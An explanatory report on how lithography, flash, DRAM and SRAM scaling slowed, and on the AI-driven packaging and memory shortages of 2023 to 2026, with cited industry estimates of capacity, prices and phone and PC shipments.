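Lens makers could cancel the effect by combining crystals in two orientations, but each crystal took about three months to make, and the setback delayed development by six to twelve months. The masks and their protective films were also late. Intel needed development machines by the end of 2004 to start production in 2007, and concluded that they would not be ready. Schott, a German lens maker, disagreed and promised suitable lenses by 2007. Peter Silverman, who ran Intel's development of lithography equipment, answered that 157-nanometre light might still suit the following generation, but that each delay left fewer generations over which to recover the cost. *The 157-nm Good/Bad News from Intel* (2003) reports that machine makers had by then spent an estimated hundreds of millions of dollars on the technology.

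Meanwhile, engineers had found a cheaper way to get a finer image. If a film of water fills the gap between lens and wafer, 193-nanometre light has a wavelength of only 134 nanometres in the water, which is shorter than 157. This method, called immersion, works with the old lasers and most of the old lens materials. *Status of 157-nm optical lithography* (2005) traces it from a concept in early 2002 to early production machines due in late 2004 and early 2005. Hogan's *Forum Suggests Lithography Driven to Drink* describes an industry forum where representatives of 120 companies picked immersion as the most likely choice for 2007 and 2009. Schott may therefore have been right about its lenses, but few customers would have wanted them by 2007.

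### Printing one layer in several passes

Immersion lithography with water can't go much beyond a numerical aperture of 1.35, because the aperture can't exceed water's refractive index of 1.44. This limited a single exposure to a half-pitch of about 40 nanometres. While chipmakers waited for EUV, they made finer features by multiple patterning, which prints one layer in several passes.

In the simplest version of multiple patterning, the factory prints every second line, etches those lines into the wafer, and then prints the lines in between with a second mask. The two passes have to line up to within a few nanometres. Another version needs only one exposure for the lines. The factory prints temporary lines, coats their sides with a thin film and then removes the lines, which leaves two thin walls in place of each one. Doing this twice reduces a pitch of 80 nanometres to 40 and then 20. The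 walls are always parallel, though, so the factory needs more masks to cut them into a useful circuit.

Each extra pass requires another round of coating, exposure, etching, cleaning and inspection. A 28-nanometre chip needed roughly 40 to 50 masks, and a 7-nanometre chip made without EUV needed around 80. Since each mask adds a day or more to production, the 7-nanometre wafers spend at least a month longer in the factory, and engineers wait longer to learn whether a correction has worked. Defects also accumulate. If 99 percent of chips survive each pass, 90 percent work when ten critical layers are printed once each, but only 67 percent work when each layer needs four passes.

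Intel's 10-nanometre process is the best-known case of multiple patterning going wrong. Intel had planned it for about 2016 but did not ship it in volume until 2019. In 2018 its chief executive, Brian Krzanich, told investors that some features needed four, five or six passes and that this was hurting yields. Intel had set the pitch of its finest wires at 36 nanometres, slightly too small for two passes with immersion lithography to produce reliably, so it needed fourfold patterning. For its 7-nanometre process, TSMC chose a 40-nanometre pitch, which two passes could produce, and in 2018 it was mass-producing chips of similar density, also without EUV.

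Multiple patterning therefore worked, but it left little room for aggressive shrinking. It may not have been the only cause of Intel's delay, since Intel changed the metal in its smallest wires and several other things at the same time. The delay led to the loss of Intel's technical lead, which LaPedus (2025), in *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm*, dates to around 2017. Chinese chipmakers, which can't buy EUV machines, still depend on multiple patterning for their most advanced chips.

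### EUV arrives ten years late

In 2003 Intel expected EUV to be ready for the 32-nanometre node, due in 2009. Samsung began production with it in late 2018 and TSMC in 2019, both at 7 nanometres. In the meantime, chipmakers used the older 193-nanometre light for four nodes and the first version of a fifth.

The main difficulty was getting enough light. Glass and air both absorb 13.5-nanometre light, so an EUV machine works in a vacuum and uses mirrors instead of lenses. Each mirror reflects at most about 70 percent of the light, so only about 3 percent is left after ten mirrors. A laser produces the light by striking about 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. Early sources supplied about 10 watts when factories needed about 250, and at 10 watts an exposure takes 25 times as long. ASML, the only company that makes these machines, demonstrated 250 watts in 2017. Dylan Patel, in *Deep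 dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, expects ASML's supply of machines to be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030.

EUV let chipmakers print in one pass what had taken three or four, but the finest layers soon needed several EUV passes. The second version of TSMC's 3-nanometre process uses fewer EUV exposures than the first. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimates that this second version fits about 56 percent more transistors per unit area than TSMC's 5-nanometre process and costs about 35 percent more. The saving per transistor is about 15 percent, which SemiAnalysis calls the weakest for any major process in over 50 years. Density kept growing during and after the EUV delay, but buyers saved much less per transistor.

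### Why flat flash memory stopped shrinking

A flash cell is a transistor with an extra electrode, the floating gate, surrounded by insulation. To write data, the chip applies about 20 volts to force electrons through the insulation onto the floating gate, where they stay for years without power. The trapped electrons raise the voltage at which the transistor turns on. To read the cell, the chip applies a voltage between the turn-on voltages of the charged and uncharged states and checks whether current flows. A cell can store two bits if the chip can distinguish four levels of charge, and three bits if it can distinguish eight.

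Flash makers had already used multiple patterning to get below 20 nanometres, and they could have printed even smaller cells. *NAND Technology* (Parat, 2013), a talk from Intel, explains why the cells were getting worse as they shrank. A smaller floating gate holds fewer electrons, so each one that escapes matters more. If a full cell holds 100 electrons, storing two bits puts the levels 33 electrons apart, and losing 17 is enough to confuse one level with the next. With three bits, losing about 7 is enough. Neighbouring cells also interfered with each other, because charge on one floating gate shifts the turn-on voltage of the next, and the effect is stronger the closer they are.

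Designers also had to keep the writing voltage near 20 volts while the gaps shrank, because a lower voltage would have required thinner insulation, which would have let the electrons leak away. Parat calculates that at about 10 nanometres the electric field between adjacent control wires would reach about 10 million volts per centimetre. Silicon dioxide, the usual insulator, breaks down at roughly that strength.

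Parat still expected flat flash to reach the low end of the 10-to-20-nanometre range. Two years later, Choe (2015) predicted that the last flat generation would be 10 or 9 nanometres. But manufacturers stopped at about 15, partly because they could move to vertical flash, which was better.

### Stacking layers

Samsung began mass-producing vertical flash in August 2013, with a chip that had 24 layers of cells. Engadget's *Samsung ships first 3D vertical NAND flash, defies memory scaling limits* (2013) reports that the company presented it as an answer to interference between cells. Samsung's 2014 white paper on the technology gives a spacing of 30 to 40 nanometres between cells, compared with 15 to 16 in the flat chips of the time. The wider spacing reduced interference, and so did replacing the floating gate with an insulating film that traps electrons in place. In Samsung's tests, the new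 cells survived 35,000 rounds of writing and erasing, about two to three times as many as its older 21-nanometre flat cells.

Stacking layers lowers the price per bit because one round of fine printing serves every layer. If a factory had to print each layer separately, 24 layers would cost nearly 24 times as much as one, and the price per bit would hardly fall. The factory deposits dozens of plain films one on top of another, etches holes through the whole stack at once, and lines each hole with the materials that form the cells. Toshiba engineers presented this method in 2007, six years before the first product.

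The cells in the first stack were very wide. 3D InCites (2014) measured a footprint of 155 by 260 nanometres, about 31 times the area of a cell in Micron's 16-nanometre flat chip. The stack therefore needed about 31 layers to fit as many cells into the same area, and it had 24. Each bit took up about 840 square nanometres, compared with 660 in the flat chip. Samsung's next generation had 32 layers, just enough to match the flat chip's density, and each layer added after that raised the density further.

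The table shows density from that point on, measured across the whole chip, including the circuits around the cells. By that measure, the first vertical chip was already ahead. The figures for 2018 to 2021 come from AnandTech (2021), the 2022 figure comes from Prachi Patel of IEEE Spectrum, and the last figure comes from Tom's Hardware's *Samsung unveils 10th Gen V-NAND*.

| Year shown | Maker | Layers | Bits per cell | Gigabits per mm² |
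|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Micron (flat, 16 nm) | 1 | 2 | 0.74 |
| 2014 | Samsung | 24 | 2 | 0.96 |
| 2018 | Kioxia and Western Digital | 96 | 3 | 5.95 |
| 2019 | Kioxia and Western Digital | 128 | 3 | 7.8 |
| 2021 | SK Hynix | 176 | 3 | 10.8 |
| 2022 | Micron | 232 | 3 | 14.6 |
| 2025 | Samsung | over 400 | 3 | 28 |

Density rose 29-fold from Samsung's first vertical flash chip to its latest. Additional layers account for a factor of about 17, and a third bit per cell accounts for another factor of 1.5. All other changes, such as packing the holes closer together and moving the control circuits underneath, account for the remaining increase of less than 20%. Manufacturers presented a 96-layer chip in 2018, although Choe had forecast in 2015 that 48 and 64 layers would be possible but 96 and 128 would not.

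Stacking is also starting to reach its limits. Samsung's *[FMS 2026 3D & NAND Innovation Award] V10 BV-NAND* (2026) describes how stress in more than 400 layers of film warped the wafers, and how extra layers made the control wires slower and more power-hungry. Samsung now builds the cells and control circuits on separate wafers and bonds them together. TrendForce reports that SK Hynix aimed for a chip in the 400-layer class but settled for 375 layers because taller stacks were too hard to make. Kioxia once thought it could reach 1,000 layers by 2027, according to Blocks and Files' *Kioxia plots tech route to 1,000 layer 3D NAND by 2027*, but its newest design has 332. In *The success story of NAND Flash memory*, the research institute imec expects the present cell to run out of room by about 2030 and proposes a differently shaped cell to replace it.

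### Why the DRAM capacitor resists shrinking

DRAM stores each bit as charge on a capacitor, which a single transistor connects to a wire called the bitline. Hundreds of cells share each bitline. To read a cell, the chip sets the bitline to a resting voltage and opens the transistor, and the cell's charge spreads out over both the capacitor and the wire. Woo, Elsasser and Song (2025), in *Scaling DRAM Technology to Meet Future Demands*, give the resulting change in the bitline's voltage as

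ΔV = (V_S − V_BL) / (1 + C_BL / C_S),

where V_S is the voltage stored in the cell, V_BL is the resting voltage, and C_S and C_BL are the capacitances of the cell and the bitline.

*The Memory Wall* (Patel, Koch and Tanj, 2024) puts the cell's capacitance at 6 to 7 femtofarads, enough to hold about 40,000 electrons, and the bitline's at more than 30 femtofarads, about five times as much. If the cell stores 1.1 volts and the bitline rests at 0.55, reading the cell shifts the bitline by 0.55/6 volts, or 92 millivolts. An amplifier at the end of the bitline has to detect this shift, and small mismatches between the amplifier's transistors can hide a few tens of millivolts. Halving the cell's capacitance would cut the signal to 50 millivolts. Shrinking the amplifier too would increase its mismatches, making the weaker signal even harder to detect.

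Charge also leaks away, so the chip has to rewrite every cell at regular intervals, as often as every 32 milliseconds. From Woo and colleagues' formula, the longest safe interval is

t = (C_S / leakage current) × [V − (1 + C_BL / C_S) × V_min].

V is how far the stored voltage starts above the resting voltage, and V_min is the smallest signal the amplifier can read. With V at 0.55 volts and V_min at 30 millivolts, halving C_S shortens the interval by 70 percent, because the cell holds less charge and can lose a smaller share of it before the signal becomes too small to read.

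Designers therefore try to keep the capacitance constant as the cell gets narrower. Capacitance depends on surface area, so a capacitor made 1.4 times thinner has to be 1.4 times taller, which doubles its ratio of height to width (Semiconductor Engineering, *What Is DRAM's Future*). DRAM capacitors are now about 1,000 nanometres tall, and the ratio is approaching 100 to 1. To build them, the factory has to etch billions of perfectly straight holes and coat the walls with several films, each a few nanometres thick.

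At its fastest, DRAM density doubled every 18 months, which is about a 100-fold increase in a decade. Patel and colleagues estimate that it has only doubled over the past decade, and SemiAnalysis' *Memory Mania* repeats the figure in 2026. Annual growth has therefore fallen from 58 percent to 7 percent. Micron's 1β generation, from 2022, stores 0.435 gigabits per square millimetre. Samsung and SK Hynix have both used EUV for DRAM since about 2021, but density has not increased much because the cell's main problem was holding enough charge, and finer printing did little to fix that.

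### SRAM cells stop at 0.021 square micrometres

SRAM sits on the logic die. Its cell has no capacitor. Four transistors form a loop that holds a 1 or a 0 for as long as the power is on, and two more connect the loop to the bitlines. The loop must be stable enough to survive a read but weak enough for a write to flip it, so the strengths of the six transistors must stay in proportion. As transistors shrink, the random differences between them grow, and a large chip has hundreds of millions of cells, nearly all of which have to work.

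From about 2011 until recently, the most advanced transistors also came in fixed steps, because their channels were upright fins and designers had to use a whole number of them. The densest SRAM cells already used one fin per transistor, so designers could not shrink them by removing fins. Logic circuits used more fins per transistor, and designers shrank them partly by reducing that number.

| TSMC process | Volume production | SRAM cell (µm²) |
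|---|---|---|
| 16 nm | 2015 | 0.074 |
| 7 nm | 2018 | 0.027 |
| 5 nm | 2020 | 0.021 |
| 3 nm, first version | 2022 | 0.0199 |
| 3 nm, second version | 2023 | 0.021 |
| 2 nm | 2025 | 0.021 |

WikiChip's *IEDM 2022* (2022) calculates how this affects a chip with 10 billion transistors, 40 percent of them in SRAM. At 16 nanometres, the chip covers 255 square millimetres, and SRAM takes up 17.6 percent of it. The chip shrinks to 56 square millimetres at 5 nanometres and about 44 at 3 nanometres, but the SRAM occupies 12.6 square millimetres in both, nearly 30 percent of the smaller chip. As in Amdahl's law, the part that doesn't improve limits the whole, so this chip can't get below 12.6 square millimetres however small the logic becomes.

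At 2 nanometres, TSMC replaced the fins with stacked horizontal sheets. TSMC's *Memory* reports an SRAM density of 38.1 megabits per square millimetre, 10 percent better than the previous generation, although the cell still measures 0.021 square micrometres. The gain came from the circuits around the cells. LaPedus explains that the new transistors leak less relative to the current they carry when on, so a bitline can serve 512 cells instead of 256, and the chip needs fewer amplifiers. This can't continue for long, because the cells already cover about four-fifths of the area, and removing all the other circuits would raise density by only a quarter.

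Intel was further behind and has had more room to improve. Its cell shrank from 0.0312 square micrometres in the process it calls Intel 7 to 0.024 in Intel 4, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's 3nm Node*, and LaPedus gives 0.021 for its newest process, 18A. Two companies with different designs have now reached the same size, which suggests the limit isn't specific to TSMC. Researchers at imec have presented designs with nearly twice the density of TSMC's 3-nanometre SRAM, but for processes beyond 2 nanometres. Designers can already put SRAM on a separate die. AMD has bonded extra cache memory on top of its processors since 2022, which adds capacity without enlarging the processor, though the buyer pays for the second die and for bonding it.

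### What flash could give up

Manufacturers found a replacement for the flat flash cell but not for the DRAM cell because the two use their stored electrons differently, not because of how many they hold. A DRAM cell holds hundreds of times as many electrons as a late flat flash cell, but that charge is itself the signal, so the cell needs a large capacitor to supply it. In flash, the stored charge controls a current that comes from elsewhere, so a little charge can produce a readable signal.

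Flash users also tolerate slow reads. Samsung's first vertical chip took about 49 microseconds to read a page, roughly a thousand times as long as a DRAM read takes. This tolerance allowed its makers to build the transistors from polysilicon, which a factory can deposit inside a deep hole but which conducts poorly and leaks. DRAM cells can't leak that much. If a cell may lose half its 40,000 electrons in 32 milliseconds, its leakage has to stay below about 0.1 picoamperes. A logic transistor 50 nanometres wide, at the designers' limit of 100 nanoamperes per micrometre, leaks 50,000 times as much. Most designs for stacked DRAM therefore use layers of crystalline silicon, which are much harder to grow on top of one another.

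The capacitor takes up space too. Woo and colleagues show stacked designs in which it lies on its side. At Micron's density of 0.435 gigabits per square millimetre, each bit uses about 2,300 square nanometres of chip. A capacitor 1,000 nanometres long in a strip 50 nanometres wide would cover 50,000 square nanometres, so a stack would need more than 20 layers to match Micron's density, unless designers can shorten the capacitor. Flash needed 31 layers to break even and passed that number with its second product, but its makers could form all the layers at once from simple films.

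High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also stacked, but it doesn't solve this problem. Manufacturers finish each DRAM die before stacking it, so eight dies cost at least eight times as much as one. In 2024, HBM cost at least three times as much per gigabyte as ordinary DRAM.

### Plans for 3D DRAM

DRAM makers are first taking a smaller step, which is to stand each cell's transistor upright beneath its capacitor. Engineers measure cell area in units of F², where F is the width of the finest line. DRAM cells have occupied 6F² since 2007, and TechInsights' *DRAM Scaling Trend and Beyond* suggests that this layout may end at about 10 nanometres. An upright transistor reduces the cell to 4F², a third less. Cells cover about half of a DRAM chip, so the whole chip would hold about 20 percent more bits per unit area, or up to 50 percent more if the remaining circuits also shrank by a third.

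Samsung produced its first working DRAM die with upright transistors in March 2026 and plans mass production in 2028, according to TrendForce's *Samsung Reportedly Produces Sub-10nm 10a DRAM Working Die Using 4F Square, VCT* (2026). In 2024 it was aiming for 2027, according to KED Global's *Samsung to unveil 400-layer bonding vertical NAND for AI servers by 2026*. SK Hynix has a similar cell on its roadmap, followed by stacked DRAM, and DIGITIMES reports that the company is concerned about the cost of stacking. Micron is skipping the upright transistor and working directly on stacked DRAM, according to Hsiao's *Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly accelerate VCT DRAM development*. None of the three makes stacked DRAM in volume yet.

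The Chinese manufacturer CXMT demonstrated a 4F² cell with upright transistors in 2023, years ahead of the market leaders. Patel and colleagues read this as a sign of weakness, because CXMT probably had trouble printing finer lines, while its rivals could still shrink the old cell a little and didn't need to risk a new one. That fits Rosenberg's view that a bottleneck pushes engineers towards new designs, and the same pattern may partly explain why stacked DRAM is late. Flat flash was failing outright by 2013, whereas DRAM has been improving by a few percent a year. This slow progress is bad for buyers, but it has never forced DRAM makers to start again with a new design.

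Other memories might bypass the capacitor. SK Hynix and Kioxia have shown a magnetic memory that stores 0.49 gigabits per square millimetre, slightly more than Micron's DRAM. Micron has matched its own DRAM's density with a ferroelectric memory, but it costs too much to make, and the magnetic memories on sale hold megabytes rather than gigabytes. For now, to supply many more DRAM bits, a manufacturer has to process more wafers, and once its factories are full it has to build another factory.

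## The packaging and memory shortages of 2023 to 2026

Packaging was the first component to run short when orders for AI chips surged in 2023. TSMC expanded its CoWoS packaging lines so quickly that memory had become the tighter limit by 2025, and at the end of 2026 buyers were still short of both. The two shortages differed mainly in how fast producers could respond, since packaging equipment takes months to arrive and a memory factory takes years to build.

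### How Epoch AI measures the bottleneck

Chip designers don't publish how many wafers or memory stacks they use, so Epoch AI uses sales to estimate how many AI chips Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon produced, and adds the finished and half-finished chips that Nvidia and AMD held in stock. It then multiplies by the logic, memory and packaging each model needs, allowing for defective parts, and divides by world supply to get AI's share of each. To estimate the supply of logic wafers, it divides TSMC's revenue from advanced wafers by an estimated price per wafer and scales the result up to include other manufacturers, which gives 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers for the chips of 2025. Its estimate for packaging, based on analysts' estimates of TSMC's capacity, is 580,000 to 625,000 wafers. Nearly every input is uncertain, so Epoch AI repeats the calculation with random values from plausible ranges and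 reports the median.

On these estimates, the four designers' 12 percent share of advanced logic was about 400,000 wafers. They could have outbid phone and PC makers for more, which they could hardly have done for packaging or HBM. But logic was not plentiful, because TSMC's advanced lines were busy. Epoch AI expects logic to become a more serious bottleneck as chips such as Nvidia's Rubin move to the 3-nanometre node.

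The quarterly figures show the bottleneck shifting from packaging to memory during 2025. The four designers took nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, and 80 to 85 percent after TSMC added capacity. Their share of HBM jumped in early 2025, and by the second half of the year they were buying almost all of it. Part of that jump came from American export controls, which had just shut out Chinese buyers and so raised everyone else's share. HBM had also been scarce for longer than the shares suggest. In October 2025, SK Hynix said it had consistently sold out of HBM since 2023, according to Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix*.

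### CoWoS grows ninefold and stays short

The table shows TSMC's estimated CoWoS capacity. TSMC doesn't disclose the real figures.

| End of year | Wafers per month |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 |
| 2026 | about 130,000 |
| 2028 (planned) | 260,000 |

Epoch AI uses the figures up to 2025, and the later ones come from AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026). An October estimate in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives over 106,000 wafers a month for 2026 and a target of 227,000 for 2027. The two estimates for 2026 may be compatible, since a steady rise from 70,000 to 130,000 over the year would average 100,000. On either estimate, capacity is at least seven times what it was three years earlier.

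Even so, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" in July 2026, according to *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026). Expansion had relieved the 2024 shortage, but demand then grew to fill the new lines. By July, TSMC expected to need 1.9 times as much chipmaking equipment as it had first estimated. Packaging tools that had taken three to six months to arrive now took up to eight, and TSMC reportedly stopped negotiating their price to get them on time. It was also considering charging up to 20 percent more for CoWoS.

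Wafer counts overstate the growth in the number of chips, because the packages are getting bigger. Engineers measure package size in reticles. One reticle is 858 square millimetres, the largest area a lithography machine can print in one exposure. TSMC now mass-produces packages of 5.5 reticles and plans 14-reticle packages for 2028, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC's details next-gen CoWoS roadmap*. By area alone, a 300-millimetre wafer has room for at most 14 of the smaller packages or 5 of the larger. If every customer moved from the smaller size to the larger, twice as many wafers would produce fewer packages than before, though each would contain much more logic and memory.

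Finished packages also need testing. Nvidia's Blackwell chips reportedly take three to four times as long to test as the previous generation, and Rubin could take up to seven times as long, so test equipment could run short next.

### Intel's alternative arrives late

Customers who couldn't get enough CoWoS looked for substitutes, most prominently Intel's EMIB. CoWoS puts a layer of silicon under all the dies, while EMIB sets small silicon bridges into the package's base only where two dies meet, so it needs much less silicon. Tom's Hardware's *Intel's EMIB-T packaging technology set for fab rollout this year* cites analysts who put EMIB's cost in the low hundreds of dollars per chip, compared with $900 to $1,000 for CoWoS on a chip like Rubin.

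Intel has produced EMIB in volume since 2017, but the original version didn't suit the most powerful AI chips. Its bridges had no vertical connections, so power had to take a longer path around them, which limited how much current the dies could draw. EMIB-T, the new version, carries power straight up through the bridge. According to Hardwareluxx's *Intel Foundry konkretisiert EMIB-T*, Intel had completed the first customer designs by December 2026 and plans to increase production in 2027.

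EMIB therefore did little to relieve the shortage before the end of 2026. Taiwanese analysts cited in TecnoAndroid's *TSMC CoWoS* expect EMIB-T to supply the equivalent of 15,000 to 20,000 CoWoS wafers a month in 2027 and 40,000 to 45,000 in 2028. That would be less than a tenth of TSMC's target for 2027 and about a sixth of its planned capacity for 2028. Other packaging firms, such as Amkor and ASE, have taken some of the excess demand. TSMC could still consider a 20 percent price rise, which suggests that its customers did not yet have much choice of supplier.

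### Why HBM uses so many wafers

HBM production is harder to expand, partly because it uses up so much of the industry's DRAM capacity. *Scaling the Memory Wall* (Patel, Xie and Bennett, 2025) describes how manufacturers make HBM. They etch holes through each DRAM die and fill them with metal to form vertical wires called through-silicon vias. They then grind the wafer thin, add tiny solder bumps to both sides, and stack eight or twelve dies on a base die. The stack exchanges data with the AI chip over more than 1,000 wires, so it needs packaging as dense as CoWoS.

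A wafer of HBM holds a third to a quarter as many usable bits as a wafer of ordinary DRAM. Micron has told investors that the ratio is about three to one for HBM3E, the generation in most current AI chips, and that it expects a higher ratio for HBM4. The largest cause is HBM's lower density, because the vias take up space. Patel and colleagues give SK Hynix's HBM3 a density of 0.16 gigabits per square millimetre, compared with 0.296 for one of the company's ordinary DRAM chips, which alone accounts for a factor of 1.85.

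Stacking adds to the loss, because one bad bond can ruin a whole stack of good dies. If each bond succeeds 99 percent of the time, 92 percent of eight-die stacks and 89 percent of twelve-die stacks work. For a twelve-die stack, the lower density, the failed bonds and the silicon in the base die bring the ratio to about 2.3. The ratio would reach three if HBM dies passed their own tests only about three-quarters as often as ordinary DRAM dies. This is a rough calculation, but it fits the view of Patel and colleagues that makers lose more in producing the dies than in stacking them. One difficulty is delivering enough power to the upper dies through the vias.

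Makers can increase HBM output faster than DRAM output as a whole, because converting an existing line mainly requires extra tools for the vias and bumps. But every converted wafer reduces the supply of ordinary memory, so the HBM shortage became a shortage of DRAM in general. A Samsung executive expected HBM to rise from 20 percent of DRAM production in 2026 to nearly 30 percent in 2027, according to Engadget's *There is no end in sight for the GPU supply problem*. If those percentages refer to wafers and total capacity stays the same, ordinary DRAM falls from 80 wafers in every hundred to about 70, a drop of about an eighth. If HBM needs three times as many wafers for the same number of bits, the ten converted wafers yield as many bits as three and a third wafers of ordinary DRAM.

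### A shortage that followed a glut

More factories would have eased both shortages, but memory makers had little reason to build them in 2023. After the pandemic boom in electronics ended, the industry held 31 weeks of memory inventory in the first quarter of that year, according to TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®*. SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won in 2023, and both it and its competitors cut investment. A new memory factory costs $15 billion to $20 billion and usually takes several years to start production, according to CSIS's *AI Has a Memory Problem*. To have new factories running by 2026, memory makers would have had to commit to that spending during the downturn.

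Chipmakers remained cautious after demand returned. In Tom's Hardware's *A deeper look at the tightened chipmaking supply chain*, the analyst Ben Bajarin said of the industry that "everybody's very concerned about overcapacity." Soo Kyoum Kim of the market research firm IDC argues in *Why the memory market is still tight* (2026) that memory makers are deliberately limiting expansion and letting prices reflect scarcity. If so, the shortage results partly from the makers' choices as well as from the time it takes to build factories.

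### More memory per chip, then higher prices

The four designers' spending on chip components rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and HBM accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Memory's estimated share of component spending rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025. This rise is probably real, because Epoch AI's ranges for the two periods, 48 to 56 percent and 60 to 67 percent, don't overlap if only the cost of memory is uncertain. They do overlap if the estimates for all the other components are off in the opposite direction from the memory estimate.

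Memory's share of chip costs could have risen because memory became more expensive or because each chip used more of it. If the other parts had cost the same, memory spending per chip would have had to rise by 57 percent to raise the share that much. Nvidia doubled the memory per chip between the H200 and the B300, which would be more than enough even if memory prices hadn't changed. But the B300 also has two large logic dies where the H200 has one, so the other parts cost more too, and it isn't possible to tell from the shares alone whether higher memory prices contributed.

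Contract prices are better evidence, and they suggest that quantity mattered most until the end of 2025. Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025) summarises a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that HBM prices would fall in 2026, because the three makers were competing harder and buyers had healthy stocks. Those stocks also cast some doubt on whether HBM was the binding bottleneck of 2025, since buyers don't usually have healthy stocks of a component they are desperate for.

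Prices became much more important in 2026, led by those of ordinary DRAM. HBM and ordinary DRAM compete for the same wafers, so a maker compares what each earns per wafer. If a wafer yields three times as many bits of ordinary DRAM as of HBM, HBM has to sell for three times as much per bit to bring in the same revenue. In mid-2025, HBM3E cost a little more than four times as much as DDR5, the current standard memory for servers and PCs, so a wafer of HBM earned about a third more. That advantage disappeared once DDR5 prices rose by a third while HBM prices stayed flat. TrendForce predicted that DDR5 would be more profitable than HBM from the first quarter of 2026, and Wccftech's *Memory Giants Gain Pricing Power Over AI Firms* reports that TrendForce later found its prediction had been right.

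Memory makers could now demand higher prices from HBM customers, because they could use the wafers for DDR5 instead. The Australian bank Macquarie expects HBM prices to more than double in 2027, according to UDN's *SK海力士財報超狂*, and estimates that memory already makes up about a third of spending on AI data centres. If the price of the memory doubled and nothing else changed, the same data centre would cost about a third more.

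Ordinary DRAM has already had larger price increases. TrendForce's *AI Server Demand to Drive Memory Contract Price Increases in 2Q26* (2026) projected that contract prices would rise 58 to 63 percent in the second quarter of 2026 alone. Shanghai Metals Market's *AI Server Growth Demand Supports Q4 Memory Contract Price Uptrend* reported that TrendForce expected a smaller rise of 10 to 15 percent in the fourth quarter.

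### Sold out through 2029

By November 2026, some memory chips cost ten times as much as they had a year earlier. Buyers and sellers had traditionally relied on handshake deals for long-term supply. According to Hindustan Times' *The Mad Dash For Memory Chips*, they now sign binding contracts for up to five years, and customers pay 25 to 30 percent in advance. Some buyers have offered to help pay for factories, and Epoch AI mentions reports that customers offered to buy EUV machines for SK Hynix. Such offers may not give a buyer an advantage over others. A fund manager recalled Elon Musk saying he had offered Samsung financing guarantees for new factories and was told that everyone else was offering the same.

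For the third quarter of 2026, SK Hynix (2026) reported an operating profit of 83.3 trillion won on revenue of 104.6 trillion, a margin of 80 percent. It expects demand to exceed supply through 2030 because advanced memory is hard to make and factories take a long time to build. A year earlier, it had expected supply to stay tight only through 2027. The company also told investors that its DRAM and HBM were "effectively sold out" through 2029. Korea JoongAng Daily's *SK hynix says DRAM, HBM booked through 2029* reports that this counts orders still under discussion. Signed long-term agreements with 14 customers cover a little over half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028.

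Some new capacity is arriving before then. SK Hynix planned to have its M15X factory fully running by the end of 2026, according to Hardwareluxx's *Speicherboom*, and Micron expects its first new Idaho factory to start production in 2027. Most of the relief should come in 2028. Counterpoint, another research firm, expects the industry's DRAM capacity to grow by 50 percent from 2026 to 2028, or about 22 percent a year.

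Much of that growth will go to AI. Engadget reports forecasts that HBM will take nearly 30 percent of wafers in 2027 and almost 40 percent in 2029. Suppose the share in 2028 is midway between, at 35 percent. For every 100 wafers in 2026, 20 of them for HBM, there would be 150 in 2028, 52 of them for HBM. About two-thirds of the new capacity would go to HBM, and servers would compete with phones and PCs for the rest.

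### Memory moves from phones to data centres

Until the new factories open, AI companies get most of their additional memory by outbidding other buyers. Data centres will take about 70 percent of the world's memory output in 2026, according to one article from CSIS, an American think tank. Another CSIS article, *The United States’ Accelerating Memory Chip Crunch*, gives a range of 50 to 70 percent. It attributes consumer electronics firms' losses in the bidding to the fact that DRAM can account for up to 30 percent of their input costs and their customers are sensitive to price, whereas the largest cloud companies can pay more and still want every chip they can get.

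IDC's forecasts show the effect on sales. The 2025 baseline was 1.27 billion phones, and the other figures come from Mediasat's *IDC* (2026).

| | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Phones shipped | 1.09 billion (−14%) | 953 million (−12.6%) |
| Average phone price | $586 (+28.7%) | $682 (+16.5%) |
| PCs shipped | 255 million (−13.9%) | 227 million (−11.2%) |

The industry last shipped fewer than a billion phones in 2012, and PC shipments haven't been as low as 227 million since 2005. But Counterpoint forecasts that phone shipments will fall by 6 percent in 2027, about half the drop that IDC forecasts.

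Shipments of cheap phones are falling fastest. IDC expects shipments of phones under $200 to fall from 533 million in 2025 to about 180 million in 2027. As Bez Kabli's *IDC cuts 2027 forecast for sub-$200 phones by 105 million* (2026) points out, this raises the average price even if no manufacturer changes its prices, so the average overstates how much more a given phone costs. The loss of cheap phones also means poorer countries bear more of the shortage. IDC expects shipments to fall by 20.1 percent in the Middle East and Africa in 2027, compared with 3 percent in the United States.

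IDC expects about 314 million fewer phones in 2027 than in 2025, which would free memory production for AI. If each phone had contained 6 gigabytes of DRAM, that would be about 1.9 billion gigabytes, and the same wafers could produce roughly 470 to 630 million gigabytes of HBM. At 300 gigabytes and 2.5 kilowatts per Rubin GPU, that is enough for 1.6 to 2.1 million GPUs, or four to five gigawatts of AI capacity. The real number is lower because AI servers also need ordinary DRAM. Manufacturers are also saving memory in the phones they still sell. Motorola's newest Edge phone has half the storage of the previous model and costs $50 more.

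Firms that buy in small quantities have suffered in less visible ways. W5 Technologies, an Arizona maker of military communications equipment, ordered servers months ahead of a deadline. Days after saying the servers were on their way, the supplier diverted them to a "more important order". Carmakers have trouble switching memory suppliers because they take a long time to approve new parts. In June 2026 American trade associations for these industries asked the government to intervene. The memory makers opposed intervention, arguing that interfering with prices or production could make matters worse.

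### Lasting shortage or memory cycle

The memory business has always been cyclical. High prices encourage makers to build factories, which open at about the same time, and prices collapse. IDC's Kim argues that AI has broken this pattern because each new AI service adds permanently to the demand for memory, while phone and PC sales rise and fall with the seasons and upgrade cycles. Micron's chief executive, Sanjay Mehrotra, expects memory supply to be even tighter in 2027 and 2028 than in 2026.

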